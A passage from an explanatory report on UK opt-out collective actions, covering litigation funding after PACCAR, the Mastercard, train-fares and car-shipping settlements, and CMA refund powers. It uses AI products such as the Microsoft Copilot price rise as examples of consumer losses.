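| Salmon buyers (refused in 2026) | About £24 million | Planned budget with VAT, plus £5.26 million for insurance |
| Advertisers against Google (certified in 2026) | About £30 million | Planned budget |
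| Shoppers against Mastercard (settled for £200 million) | £45.57 million | The funder's costs up to November 2024, plus the cost of settling and paying out |

Only the Mastercard figure consists mainly of money already spent. It leaves out any costs Mastercard had to repay along the way.

### From a percentage to a multiple

Funders used to take a percentage of the damages. PACCAR, an American truck maker facing a group claim over a cartel, argued that such a deal was a damages-based agreement, which Parliament had banned in opt-out claims. In 2023 a majority of the Supreme Court agreed, according to the court's summary of a later case. Ministers had meant the ban to stop lawyers from taking a share of the damages, but it now applied to funders too. A funder could pay for an opt-out case for years without an enforceable right to any of the damages.

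Funders rewrote their contracts so that they would receive a multiple of what they had invested. The change matters most when the damages are small. Suppose a funder spends £20 million:

| Damages | Funder takes 30 per cent | Funder takes three times its outlay |
|---|---|---|
| £100 million | £30 million | £60 million |
| £200 million | £60 million | £60 million |
| £1 billion | £300 million | £60 million |

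If the funder's return is a multiple of what it spends, the class does better in a very large case and worse in a modest one. The funder also earns more as the case gets more expensive, whatever the class recovers. BCLP reports that many people who responded to the government thought this could set the funder's interests against those of the class.

Apple, Sony, Mastercard and Visa argued that the rewritten contracts were also damages-based agreements. The argument had some logic, because in one claim against Apple the funder's return could not exceed the damages, according to the law firm Backhouse Jones, and so still depended partly on how much the class won. The Court of Appeal rejected the argument in 2025. Sir Julian Flaux, one of the judges, reasoned that accepting it would make funding in the Tribunal "practically impossible", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Challenge to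 British litigation-funding fails*. The Supreme Court then refused to hear an appeal by Apple and Visa, according to Litigation Finance Insider's *UK Supreme Court rejects Apple's final bid to appeal*. On 8 October 2025, it had already refused to hear Apple's argument that a funder should not be paid before the class (UK Supreme Court, 2025).

Funders can therefore agree to be paid a multiple of their outlay, but agreements for a percentage of damages remain unenforceable in opt-out claims. The Conservative government introduced a bill to reverse the PACCAR ruling in March 2024, but it did not pass before the general election. In June 2025 the Civil Justice Council recommended reversing the ruling for both past and future agreements. In December the Labour government promised a law that would apply only to future agreements, according to Lewis Silkin's *Legislation to reverse PACCAR decision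 and regulate litigation funding agreements* (2026). It also promised "proportionate" regulation of funders.

The courts minister, Sackman, told an MP in a written answer that the bill would come "when parliamentary time allows" (*Civil Proceedings*, 2026). The King's Speech of 13 May 2026, which set out the government's planned laws, did not include it (Akin, *UK Government Omits PACCAR Fix From 2026 King's Speech*, 2026). John Sorabji, who co-chaired the Council's working party, called the omission "deeply disappointing" (Association of Costs Lawyers, *CJC working party members decry lack of action on litigation funding reform*). News searches in late 2026 found no bill.

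The delay has done less harm than the funding industry feared. In November 2025, Pinsent Masons' *Regulatory outlook for collective actions in 2026 and beyond* noted that no case appeared to have ended because of PACCAR.

### The fight over the Mastercard money

A funder with an enforceable contract can still receive much less than it expected. Walter Merricks settled his claim against Mastercard in December 2024 for £200 million, 1.4 per cent of the £14 billion he had originally claimed. His funder, Innsworth, thought the sum very low and opposed the settlement.

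The Tribunal approved the settlement anyway in May 2025. It set aside £100 million for class members who came forward, up to £70 each, and £45.57 million to repay Innsworth's costs. It also allowed Innsworth a profit of 50 per cent on its investment, to come out of the remaining £54.43 million. That brought Innsworth's total to about £68 million, or 34 per cent of the settlement, according to Monckton Chambers' *Merricks' Collective Settlement Proceedings* (2026), a case note from barristers' chambers that acted for Merricks.

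Innsworth wanted the Tribunal to divide the money equally among the whole class instead, so that each person could claim about £4.50 and Innsworth would receive any unclaimed money. New Law Journal's *Merricks funder loses settlement challenge* (2026) says that in practice Innsworth would have received all the money, since few people would bother to claim £4.50.

Innsworth could not appeal because it had taken part in the Tribunal's hearing only as an intervener, an outsider allowed to argue a point. It asked instead for judicial review, in which judges check whether a public body acted lawfully, as the Law Gazette explains. Two judges in the High Court dismissed the challenge in June 2026 (*Innsworth Capital Limited v The Competition Appeal Tribunal*, 2026). They held that the Tribunal had "very wide scope" to divide a settlement between funder and class, according to Global Legal Post's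 *Innsworth loses judicial review challenge to Mastercard settlement*.

Merricks said that greed had driven Innsworth's challenge. *Innsworth ruling clarifies UK antitrust court control over claim funders' returns* (Zekaria, 2026) reports that funders warned the ruling could undermine the regime. Innsworth's proposal was bad because it would have given shoppers almost nothing from a case brought in their name. But the funders have a point about the return. If Innsworth had spent its money evenly over eight years, a 50 per cent profit would be worth about 10 per cent a year, even though the claim succeeded. A funder that gets back £1.50 for every £1 it spends on winning cases has to win two out of three cases to break even.

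### When is a claim worth bringing?

A claim is worth bringing only if the damages are likely to cover the costs that the defendant won't repay, and the funder's profit, and still leave money for the class. In rough terms:

**Money for the class = damages − unrecovered costs − funder's profit**

Suppose a funder spends £20 million on a claim, including insurance. If the claim succeeds, the defendant repays £12 million of that, leaving £8 million to come out of the damages. The funder wants three times its outlay, which means a profit of £40 million. The first £48 million of damages is therefore needed to pay the funder.

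The funder's return of three times its outlay has to cover the cases that fail. If the claim has an even chance of winning, a funder that risks £20 million gets back £30 million on average, and may wait years for it. The multiple already allows for the chance of losing, so the damages in these examples are what the class would get if it won.

| Claim | Damages | Left for the class |
|---|---|---|
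| Wrong answers from a chatbot | £300,000 | Nothing |
| Hidden cheaper subscription, one year | £16 million | Nothing |
| A very large claim | £1 billion | £952 million |

The chatbot claim, in which 6,000 people each lost £50, is worth £300,000 in total and is too small to be viable. The first insurance bill alone in the salmon claim was more than 17 times that amount, and no plausible saving on lawyers would close the gap.

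The subscription claim, based on 800,000 people who each overpaid by £20, would not cover its budget. Threatening to sue wouldn't help much either, because the company's lawyers could work out that no funder would take the case to trial. But this kind of loss repeats every year. After five years the total would be £80 million, and a win would leave the class £32 million. A representative might therefore do better to wait, although the company would keep overcharging people in the meantime.

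The £1 billion claim would comfortably cover its costs at full value, but it might not if the parties settle. Settling for a tenth of its face value would bring in £100 million and leave £52 million for the class. Settling at the Mastercard rate of 1.4 per cent would bring in £14 million, less than the claim cost to run.

This helps to explain why respondents told the government that a claim now has to be worth about £500 million to attract a funder, according to Legal Futures' *Government set to allow DBAs in opt-out collective actions*. A funder that expects to recover a fifth of the amount claimed would value a £500 million claim at £100 million. The threshold is not absolute, since in July 2026 the Tribunal let buyers of haulage services serve a proposed £436 million claim on the truck maker Scania (Law360's *Haulage Buyers Win OK To Serve £436M Scania Cartel Claim*).

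How many people would have to lose £5 each? The answer depends heavily on the funder's terms. These figures use the same £20 million budget:

| Funder's total return | Taken from the damages | Class needed to break even | Class needed to keep half the damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times its outlay, as in the Mastercard case | £18 million | 3.6 million | 7.2 million |
| 3 times | £48 million | 9.6 million | 19.2 million |
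| 5 times, the upper limit in the salmon claim | £88 million | 17.6 million | 35.2 million |

On the middle assumption, a claim over a £5 loss per person needs nearly 10 million victims before the class receives any money, and about 19 million before it keeps half. The second figure is the better threshold, because a claim that pays only the lawyers and the funder has no point for consumers. It is more than a quarter of the UK's population. A search engine or the most popular chatbot could have that many British users, but few other AI products could. If the claim settled for a fifth of its value, the class would need 96 million people to keep half, which is more than the UK's population.

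A claim needs far fewer people if the loss repeats or the case costs less. Someone who overpays £5 every month loses £60 a year, and 1.6 million such people would be enough. A claim that cost £5 million instead of £20 million would need 4.8 million people who had each lost £5 once. These figures are based on the money available to the class, which can be much more than people collect.

### Five years or more

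Collective proceedings are slow. Davis and colleagues measured the average length of each stage for claims filed between 2016 and 2025:

| Stage | Average | Claims that had got to the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| Filing to certification hearing | 14 months | 35 |
| Hearing to certification decision | 4 months | 32 |
| Certification to main trial | 31 months | 8 |
| Trial to judgment | 13 months | 4 |

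The averages add up to 62 months, or just over five years. The total doesn't describe any single claim, because each average comes from a different set of claims. The last average is based on four cases. The averages also leave out claims still waiting for their next stage, so some of the slowest are missing.

The total also excludes the time between the certification decision and the formal order that lets the claim proceed. This averaged 1.5 months without an appeal and nearly 12 with one. Of the 23 claims with an order, 13 had been through an appeal. A claim appealed at that stage would therefore take about six years, not counting any appeal against the final judgment.

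The early stages have become quicker since the first cases. Claims filed between 2021 and 2024 waited about a year for a certification hearing. The £6.3 billion Amazon claim that the Tribunal provisionally allowed in October 2026 appears to be one filed 14 months earlier, in August 2025. Few claims have reached the later stages, so there is less evidence of improvement there.

AI products change much faster than opt-out claims proceed. A claim that reached judgment in December 2026 after 62 months would have started in October 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, then GPT-4o, then GPT-5 in August 2025. The 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5 are shorter than the average wait between certification and trial.

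The delay is annoying in an overcharge case, but it doesn't defeat the purpose of the claim. In the subscription example, the company still owes each person it overcharged £20 a year, even if it has replaced the assistant five times since. In a case about wrong answers, the Tribunal's ruling would come too late to protect people from the mistakes, because nobody could use the product any more. A large damages award could still make a company more careful with the next version, but only if it expected somebody to fund the claim.

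### Fewer new claims

That expectation has weakened. New claims fell from 11 in 2024 to five in 2025, and those five include only three new disputes, because two are rival claims against Google over search advertising and one is the Apple and Amazon claim that Justin Le Patourel refiled.

Funders blame the returns for their declining interest in UK claims. According to Davis and colleagues, they had been signalling a move away from the UK before the Apple judgment in October 2025, for reasons that included PACCAR and the BT defeat. That autumn, claimant law firms and funders wrote to the justice secretary, David Lammy, to warn that funding could stop altogether. They had an obvious interest in saying so, but their warning is supported by Davis and colleagues' finding that only three identifiable funders were behind the 2025 claims, all of which had funded cases before.

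The award against Apple could bring funders back if it survives the appeal, but one very large win helps claims of the same size much more than it helps a £50 million claim.

### Should lawyers be able to take a share?

In its July 2026 consultation, the government proposed lifting the ban on damages-based agreements in opt-out claims. Lawyers and funders could then take a percentage of the damages, according to Clifford Chance's *The UK government's proposed competition law reforms* (2026). For claims in the Tribunal, this would undo the effect of PACCAR without the missing bill to reverse that ruling.

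Ministers argue that more ways to pay for a claim would increase competition and make funding cheaper. They say that funding rates have fallen and claimants have done better in the Australian state of Victoria since it began allowing contingency fees in class actions in 2020. They also hope to rescue sound claims that are now too small to interest a funder. They think the old fear of speculative lawsuits has less force because lawyers who are paid only if they win have good reason to avoid weak cases, and because ministers plan to make certification harder.

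Mayer Brown is more cautious. It wants the Tribunal to approve each agreement at certification, cap the solicitors' percentage of the damages and protect the representative's independence, and it warns of more marginal claims without these safeguards. Its point about independence is a good one, because the Tribunal already worries about representatives who rely too heavily on their solicitors, and solicitors with a direct stake in the damages would have more reason to steer the case.

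Paying lawyers a percentage of the damages would protect the class's share in modest cases, but it would not make small claims viable. If lawyers funded the case that costs £20 million to run, with an even chance of winning, they would need £40 million from each win to break even over time. If the defendant paid £12 million of that, the other £28 million would have to come out of the damages. At 30 per cent, the damages would have to be at least £93 million. The lawyers' share of the £16 million subscription claim would be £4.8 million. Somebody would also still have to insure against the defendant's costs.

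Two other proposals deal with the uncertainty that the Mastercard dispute exposed. Under the first, the Tribunal would say at certification what return looks reasonable for the funder. Under the second, funders would normally receive their money as soon as the Tribunal made an award or approved a settlement. BCLP doubts that the early indication will be much use if it assumes damages close to the sum claimed, since Merricks recovered only a small part of what he claimed. It suggests that the Tribunal consider a range of outcomes, as it already does in some cases. Paying funders at once would shorten their wait and might lower the price they charge, but it would also remove any reason for them to care whether the payout to the class went well.

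Ministers also want both sides to file budgets after certification and face penalties for running up costs unreasonably, according to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Swifter, simpler, stricter*. This may help small claims more than any change to funding, because the budget determines how large a claim has to be to be worth bringing. A wealthy defendant can currently exhaust the class's budget by fighting every point.

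Filing fees would probably add only a minor cost. The Tribunal charges nothing for applications, which the government calls "out of step" with other venues for private lawsuits. The government proposes a fee linked to the value of the claim, up to a cap. This might discourage representatives from claiming £14 billion when they would accept £200 million, but it would also make it slightly more expensive to sue for a very large class. Both effects depend on the cap, which the government has yet to set. The High Court has long capped its own fee for money claims at £10,000, and a similar sum would be about 0.05% of a £20 million budget.

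## Does the money reach the people who lost it?

An opt-out claim includes people automatically, but to be paid when the case ends they normally have to hear that there is money, believe the offer is genuine and fill in a form. By late 2026 only one opt-out claim had paid its class anything, with 7,290 people sharing £216,485. That total is about ten times what JJB Sports paid football fans under the old opt-in scheme.

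### From the defendant to the class

After a judgment for the class, the Tribunal must order the defendant to pay the damages to the representative or to another person outside the class. It can set a formula for each person's share and a deadline for claiming. In a settlement, the representative proposes how to pay out the money. The Tribunal can change that plan without rejecting the settlement, as it did in the Mastercard case.

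The representative usually hires a claims administrator, a company that publicises the payout, runs a claims website, checks applications and sends the money. It can email people if somebody has their addresses. Otherwise it relies on advertising and news coverage, which many people miss.

The website may ask for proof of purchase to keep out fraudsters, but honest customers rarely keep receipts for small purchases. People also hesitate to type their bank details into an unfamiliar site in return for £30, because scammers make similar offers. Legal 500's *Distribution in Collective Proceedings* reports that Justin Gutmann, who brought the boundary fares claims, thought this had put off train passengers. The Tribunal now lists genuine payouts on its website, and the government proposes adding links to the websites of live claims. The Access to Justice Foundation wants a government portal where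 consumers can collect damages from opt-out claims, according to Legal Futures' *Change CAT settlement rules so residual damages "must go to charity"*.

### The train fares settlement

Stagecoach settled Gutmann's claim in 2024, more than a year before the Tribunal dismissed his case against the other train companies. It offered passengers up to £25 million, split into three pots with different rules on proof, and gave them six months to apply.

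According to the Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Justin Gutmann v First MTR South Western Trains Limited and Another* (2025), passengers submitted 15,274 claims. The administrator, Epiq, rejected more than half because they were fraudulent or duplicates, lacked evidence, fell outside the settlement, or came from people abroad who had not opted in. The remaining 7,290 were worth about £30 each and together used less than 0.9 per cent of the £25 million. Gutmann had hoped that 10 to 20 per cent of the class would claim.

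The payout was low mainly because most passengers never applied, despite two publicity drives. Even if Epiq had checked claims less strictly and accepted every one at £30, it would have paid out about £458,000, less than 2 per cent of the money. Stagecoach contributed £750,000 towards the cost of notifying and paying people, or about £103 for each valid claim.

Under the settlement, the lawyers and the funder also stood to receive more if fewer passengers claimed, because Gutmann could ask for up to £10.2 million of the unclaimed money to cover costs. Legal Futures pointed this out in *Train case lawyers will be paid more if fewer people claim damages* when the Tribunal approved the deal.

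In the end the Tribunal shared out the £10.2 million like this:

- £0.2 million to passengers
- £3.8 million to the Access to Justice Foundation, which the representative, lawyers, funder and insurers agreed to after the Tribunal raised the idea
- £4.48 million to solicitors and barristers
- £1.29 million to the funder
- £0.43 million to the insurers.

Stagecoach had already paid another £4.75 million towards costs. It never had to pay the other £14.8 million of the damages on offer.

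### The Mastercard settlement

Walter Merricks's funder wanted his settlement with Mastercard divided equally, but that would have given each of about 44 million people only £4.50. The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Walter Hugh Merricks CBE v Mastercard Incorporated and Others* (2025) therefore approved a plan to offer about £45 instead.

The plan assumes that about 5 per cent of the class, or 2.2 million people, will claim from the £100 million set aside for them. If fewer do, each payment rises, up to a cap of £70 when 3.24 per cent claim. Without the cap, a 2 per cent response would give each person about £113, which the Tribunal thought excessive. If more than 5 per cent claim, the Tribunal will top up the payments with whatever remains of the other £100 million after costs and the funder's return.

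The response could well be higher than 5 per cent. A survey for the two sides suggested that about 10 per cent might plausibly claim, which would reduce the payment to £22.50, according to the Law Gazette. Epiq expected to charge £2.9 million, or about £1.30 a claim, to notify the class and handle 2.2 million claims.

The £45 has little to do with what any one shopper lost. Merricks originally planned to pay people for each year they had been in the class. Somebody who turned 16 in 2007, near the end of the period, would have received a tiny sum, far less than somebody who was already an adult in 1997. The Tribunal thought that calculation too complicated for a settlement of this size.

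The offer is affordable only because about 19 in 20 people will probably ignore it. Those who claim will get ten times what they would if the settlement were split equally among everyone, and the rest will get nothing. This is only roughly fair, but half the settlement should reach shoppers, whereas less than 1 per cent of the money Stagecoach offered reached passengers.

The payout has been slow to start. Merricks and his funder ended their dispute in August 2026, when the Tribunal ordered a payment of £62.6 million to the funder. Merricks said the claims process would begin later in the year, with a nationwide publicity campaign and six months to register, and that payments would follow in the first half of 2027 (Law Gazette). People will be able to choose a bank payment, a gift voucher or a donation to charity. About 13.6 million people who shopped during the claim period will get nothing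 because they died before the case began in September 2016 and the Tribunal refused to add them to the class.

### The car-shipping settlements

Five groups of shipping companies have settled a claim over a cartel that raised the price of carrying new vehicles by sea between 2006 and 2012. Mark McLaren sued on behalf of people and businesses that bought or financed certain new vehicles between October 2006 and September 2015. Of the £92.75 million in settlements, £34 million must go to class members or charity, and up to £20.75 million more is available if class members claim more than £34 million.

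The Competition Appeal Tribunal's *Mark McLaren Class Representative Limited v MOL (Europe Africa) Ltd and Others* (2026), which approved the last settlement, describes a provisional plan to pay £3.59 a vehicle, which McLaren's side calculated by dividing the money it expected to recover by about 25 million vehicles. A family with one car would get £3.59, more than ten years after buying the car.

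McLaren commissioned a survey to predict how many would claim. People tend to exaggerate in such surveys, so the researchers also asked whether respondents had heard of a group claim over online delivery charges, which the researchers had made up. If someone said yes, they stopped counting that person as aware of the real claim. The adjustment cut the predicted response sharply:

| Total value of the person's claim | Would claim, taking answers at face value | Would claim, after the adjustment |
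|---|---|---|
| Consumer, £5 | 6.8% | 0.7% |
| Consumer, £45 | 11.5% | 1.2% |
| Consumer, £100 | 11.2% | 1.2% |
| Business, £500 | 33.3% | 3.5% |
| Business, £25,000 | 31.9% | 3.9% |

The adjusted figures are probably too low, since someone who falsely claimed to know about the invented case may also have known about the real one. But raising the payment from £45 to £100 made no difference on either measure. Once the payment reaches a modest sum, making people aware of a claim seems to matter more than paying them more, so Mastercard's £45 looks sensible.

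If owners claimed £3.59 per vehicle for 0.7 per cent of the 25 million vehicles, they would collect about £630,000. Businesses could add much more, because a company with 10,000 vans would get £35,900 for one application. The Tribunal expected very few individuals to claim but hoped for a better response from fleets. Even with that response, it thought the total would fall well short of the guaranteed money. It told McLaren to approach the large fleet operators and consider alternatives to the flat rate.

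Trade bodies can help by telling their members about the money. BVRLA's *Historic price fixing by shipping firms* (2026), a notice from the vehicle rental and leasing association, told members in May that they might soon be able to apply. In its ruling on 23 September 2026, the Competition Appeal Tribunal called the plan for distributing a £56 million fund a "fair, reasonable and practical mechanism", according to Law360's *CAT Says £56M Cartel Distribution Plan Maximizes Take-Up*. News searches in late 2026 found no figure for how many people had claimed.

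McLaren has said that the opt-out system is "working exactly as intended", as Global Legal Post's *CAT approves final settlements in £93m Car Delivery Charges class action* reports. That may be true of the settlements, but it is too early to say it of the payments:

| | Stagecoach | Mastercard | Car shipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for the class | Up to £25 million, no minimum | £100 million | £34 million guaranteed, up to £20.75 million more |
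| Payment | About £30 a claim on average | £45 expected, £70 at most | £3.59 a vehicle in the provisional plan |
| Expected response | 10 to 20 per cent | About 5 per cent | Very low for individuals, higher for fleets |
| Result by late 2026 | 7,290 valid claims, £216,485 | No payments due until 2027 | No published figure |

### Why BT's billing system mattered

A company that still bills the people it overcharged could pay them without asking them to fill in forms. This possibility helped Justin Le Patourel at an early stage of his claim against BT. BT argued that the claim should be opt-in because it knew who its landline customers were and they could be contacted. In 2022 the Court of Appeal upheld the Tribunal's decision to make the claim opt-out.

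BT's records turned out to support an opt-out claim, because if BT could identify its customers, it could also credit their accounts. Customers would then be paid without having to do anything. An opt-in claim would have made them sign up first, and many of them, often older people, probably wouldn't have. The same reasoning would help the software subscribers in the earlier invented example, because the company has every subscriber's email address and a way of paying them.

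BT won at trial, so the Tribunal never had to order it to credit customers' accounts. Legal 500 describes the Tribunal's power to make such an order as untested. The Competition Act lets the Tribunal send damages to any person outside the class that it "thinks fit", which could arguably include the defendant, on condition that it passes the money on. In a settlement the Tribunal doesn't need this power, because the company can agree to distribute the money itself. The government is keen on companies doing this, and argues that customers are more likely to trust a message from a company they already deal with.

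Account credits don't reach former customers, and a discount on future bills is worth little to someone who plans to leave. A refund to the customer's bank account or card would be better in both cases, as long as the company still has working details.

### Paying people who lost money through AI products

In the earlier example, two million subscribers each overpaid £75 for software with an AI assistant. Suppose a quarter have since cancelled. Leaving aside costs, automatic refunds to the remaining 1.5 million would return £112.5 million. If 5 per cent of the former subscribers filled in a form, they would collect another £1.9 million. A claims website for everybody, with the same 5 per cent response, would return only £7.5 million.

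Paid subscriptions are the easy case. How easily other people could get their money depends on who holds their details:

| Who lost money | What the AI company has | How it could pay them |
|---|---|---|
| Current subscriber | An account and payment details | Automatic refund or credit |
| Former subscriber | Old contact and payment details | Refund if the details still work, otherwise a claim form |
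| Subscriber who pays through an app store | An account, but perhaps no payment details | Refund through the app store |
| Free user with an account | Usually an email address | Email, then a form asking for bank details |
| Free user without an account | Little or nothing | Advertising and a claims website |
| Person affected by another business's AI | Usually nothing | Through the business that used it |

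A company could offer free users a few months of its paid service instead of cash. That would be easy to deliver, but it would do little for a passenger who missed out on £220 because of a wrong answer about flights, and it would also promote the company.

People affected by someone else's AI are often like the salmon buyers, who never dealt with the producers. Legal 500 notes that such people usually have to come forward themselves, and that small sums give them little reason to. If landlords used shared software to push up rents, the software company would not know who the tenants were, but the landlords would, and they could credit current tenants' rent accounts. That makes the landlords worth including as defendants. Drivers who paid too much for petrol because two stations' software had learned to keep prices high would be harder to find, and they might not have a claim. Payment companies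 might be able to trace those who paid by card, but nobody could trace those who paid cash.

### What happens to unclaimed money

After a judgment, unclaimed damages must go to the Access to Justice Foundation, except for any amount the Tribunal awards the representative for costs.

In a settlement, the two sides can agree to return unclaimed money to the defendant, and the Tribunal can't treat that term as unreasonable in itself. This gives the defendant a reason to prefer that nobody claims, so it is unlikely to remind its customers to claim.

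The Tribunal has since pushed settlements the other way. In the car-shipping case, it welcomed terms that send unclaimed damages to charity and let the shipping companies recover only unused money for running the payout. It also made McLaren's side and the funder's lawyers promise not to recover costs from certain guaranteed sums. In the Mastercard case, leftover money will also go to a charity, the Access to Justice Foundation. Mastercard suggested the Good Things Foundation, which helps people get online. The Tribunal chose the Access to Justice Foundation because it helps a wide range of people enforce their rights, and the class included almost every UK adult above a certain age.

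The Foundation told the government that it should ordinarily be able to expect a share of unclaimed settlement money, which no rule currently guarantees. Ministers are considering sending some or all unclaimed money to Which? instead (Legal Futures). According to BCLP, those who responded to the government recognised the Foundation's importance but noted that it has no particular focus on competition and little direct relevance to class members. Which? is closer to consumers, but it brings opt-out claims itself, so without a rule to prevent it, Which? could gain when the people it represents fail to collect their money.

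### Does it matter, if the defendant pays anyway?

Passengers got about £216,000 from the Stagecoach settlement, while lawyers, the funder and insurers got more than £10 million. In June 2026 the Tribunal approved a settlement of the Which? claim against Qualcomm that gave about 29 million smartphone buyers nothing, because Which? had concluded after the trial that it would probably lose. *The Opt-out Collective Actions Regime Review* (Averty, Clark and colleagues), the Which? response to the government's call for evidence, had already described the direct benefit to consumers as "disappointing". It still described the regime as the only realistic way for consumers to get redress for breaches of competition law, and expected much better evidence within two to five years.

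Supporters reply that group claims also discourage companies from breaking the law. The UK government lists deterrence among the regime's original aims. The claimant law firm Hausfeld, which earns money from such cases, argues in *Ministers urged not to weaken consumer and SME rights* that they make misconduct "financially unsustainable". A company deciding whether to overcharge cares how much it might have to repay, whoever receives the money. The £34 million in the car-shipping settlements costs the shipping companies the same whether it goes to motorists or to a charity.

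The deterrence argument doesn't work if unclaimed money returns to the defendant. Stagecoach would have paid £30.5 million, including its contributions to costs, if passengers had claimed everything on offer. Because few claimed, it paid about £15.7 million, which weakened whatever deterrent effect the settlement had.

Evidence that opt-out claims deter anyone is hard to find. The government's 2025 review states that they have a "clear deterrent effect" but cites no study or measurement. The effect would be difficult to measure, because an overcharge that a company decides against leaves no record. Follow-on claims come after a regulator's decision, often with a fine, so their effect is hard to separate from the regulator's. Companies have also had little to react to, since the first award of damages came only in October 2025 and Apple is trying to overturn it.

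The Mastercard case suggests that deterrence may be weak. Mastercard charged the unlawful fee from 1992 to 2008 and agreed in 2024 to pay £200 million, 1.4 per cent of the original claim. The managers who set the fee had probably left those jobs long before. Large legal bills also deter, but a company faces them whether or not it broke the law.

The strongest point on the other side comes from CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, whose *Response to Call for Evidence* (2025) says that legal action "raises costs and deters innovation". Its members are frequent targets of these claims, so it is no more neutral than Hausfeld. But the Stagecoach case shows how the problem could arise. The company paid £15.7 million to settle allegations that the Tribunal later rejected against other train companies. If payments that large deter businesses at all, they could deter lawful behaviour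 too.

Deterrence is a better reason for a stand-alone claim than for a follow-on claim, because in a stand-alone claim no regulator has acted and the company might otherwise pay nothing. It is also a better reason when the company's payment is fixed in advance. But the law puts compensation first, and the Tribunal refused to certify the salmon claim because so little of the money would have reached shoppers.

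A claim for free users of an AI product would face the same difficulty, because most of the money would probably end up with a charity. The representative would have to explain early on how it would reach people the company can't identify. The Tribunal has begun to consider distribution earlier in cases. In July 2026 it considered the distribution plan in a claim against the cable maker Nexans and others while the two sides were still preparing for trial (Competition Appeal Tribunal, *Clare Mary Joan Spottiswoode CBE v Nexans France SAS and Others*).

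## How do regulators and other countries get money back for AI users?

A regulator can order a company to refund its customers directly, without a class, a funder or a claims website. The CMA has been able to do this for breaches of consumer law since 6 April 2025. Before then, it had to persuade a court that a company had broken the law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 lets the CMA decide this itself, order redress and fine the company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover or £300,000, whichever is higher.

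Redress can mean compensation or the right to cancel a contract. The CMA can also require "choice measures", which help customers choose between suppliers. Under the CMA's *Consumer protection enforcement guidance* (2025), any such measure must be proportionate, so officials weigh the benefit to consumers against the cost to the business and any cost to consumers of getting their money. Other consumer law enforcers, such as Trading Standards, still have to go to court to use the 2024 Act.

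### The refunds so far

In the first year the CMA opened investigations into 14 businesses, settled with two and sent 157 advisory and warning letters, according to its blog post *Direct consumer enforcement* (2026). The largest case concerned hidden fees at the AA and BSM driving schools, whose owner agreed to refund more than £760,000 to learner drivers and pay a £4.2 million fine.

In June 2026 the CMA ordered refunds from two more companies. Marks Electrical, an appliance retailer, had added paid extras to orders by default. StubHub UK, a ticket resale site, had left mandatory fees out of the price it first showed. According to the CMA, StubHub must repay more than £590,000 to 51,350 customers, an average of £10.33 per transaction. The refunds go to the cards customers paid with, and nobody has to apply. StubHub will also pay a fine of £889,200, after a 40 per cent discount for admitting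 the breach and settling early, which implies a full fine of about £1.48 million.

The three cases together should return more than £1.95 million to over 170,000 customers, according to Resolver's *Over 170,000 customers are due refunds as CMA crackdown continues* (2026), a post on a consumer complaints site. That is about £11.50 each. The total is nine times what the train fares settlement paid to passengers, but far too small to support a claim in the Tribunal.

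These were easy cases, because the charges were on the company's own website and its payment records showed who had paid them. None involved an AI product, but according to Osborne Clarke's *The Digital Markets Competition and Consumers Act (DMCCA)*, the CMA found them by using AI agents to monitor the steps customers go through on many websites. That could help people who never notice a loss, since the regulator doesn't have to wait for complaints. It works best for things a visitor can see. An agent can find a hidden fee by going through a checkout, but to find a harmful error rate in a chatbot, it would have to ask thousands of questions and know the right answers.

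Regulators can obtain much larger sums. Ofgem, the energy regulator, imposed £30 million in fines over six years and secured £460 million in redress, according to Mondaq's *Consumer law*. But Ofgem supervises one industry whose customers all receive bills, while the CMA has to cover almost every consumer business in the country.

### Which powers apply to Microsoft?

The CMA opened its investigation of Microsoft on 27 July 2026. It is examining whether Microsoft told Personal and Family subscribers enough about their plans, and the difference in cost, before they renewed. In late 2026 the CMA was still gathering evidence, according to its case page, with the next update due by the end of the year.

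The case concerns an omission. The CMA is most useful in such cases because it can enforce the unfair trading rules on omissions, while customers can't. The investigation relies on those general rules, not the special regime for subscriptions due in spring 2027, as Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* (2026) explains.

Microsoft began adding Copilot to British subscriptions in January 2025, three months before the CMA got its new powers. Under the CMA's *Direct consumer enforcement guidance* (2025), if conduct began before 6 April 2025 and continued or recurred after it, the new procedure covers all of it. The CMA can fine a company for the later part, but for the earlier part it can impose only what the old law allowed, which included redress but not fines.

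Suppose one subscriber renewed at the higher price in March 2025 and another in May. Only the May renewal could count towards a fine. The CMA could probably order refunds for both, as long as Microsoft sent similar emails before and after 6 April. If the earlier emails counted as separate conduct that had already ended, the CMA would have to go to court under the old law to get the March subscriber a refund.

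The CMA has not announced which powers it will use. TLT's *CMA launches consumer protection investigation into Microsoft 365 subscriptions* (2026), a law firm's note, says only that the CMA "may" be able to impose fines of up to 10 per cent of turnover. The maximum for a company of Microsoft's size would be tens of billions of dollars, but the CMA's largest consumer fine by June 2026 was £4.2 million.

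Deciding who should get a refund is harder, since only subscribers who would have chosen the Classic plan lost anything. The CMA could require Microsoft to show every subscriber the two plans side by side and repay the difference to those who chose Classic. This would miss customers who ignored the message or had already left.

### The same price rise in other countries

Microsoft made much the same change in many countries, and regulators responded differently. Their responses are the closest thing to a controlled comparison of ways to get money back for AI users.

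Australia's ACCC sued on 27 October 2025. It needs a court to impose penalties and order compensation. The ACCC says the maximum penalty for each breach is the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or, if the court can't work out the benefit, 30 per cent of the company's adjusted turnover during the breach.

Ten days later Microsoft apologised and offered refunds (Dudley-Nicholson, *Microsoft apologises for AI confusion, offers refunds*). It wrote that it "could have been clearer" that a plan without AI was available to everyone, not only to people who were cancelling. Despite the apology, it later contested the lawsuit.

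The offer covered only subscribers who received Microsoft's email and switched to Classic by the end of 2025. Microsoft would then repay them within 30 days for the difference in price from their first renewal after 30 November 2024. People who had already cancelled had no subscription to switch, so the offer did not cover them.

The offer relied on an email to people who may have missed the two earlier ones. Some customers also got an error message when they tried to switch, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes to 2.7 million misled users*.

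The refunds could have cost Microsoft up to A$175 million, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. That is about what 2.7 million people would get back if each had paid an extra A$5 a month for 13 months, so it assumes that almost everybody would accept a refund, though nobody knew at the time how many would. Web searches in late 2026 found no figure for take-up, and no ruling or trial date in the ACCC's case.

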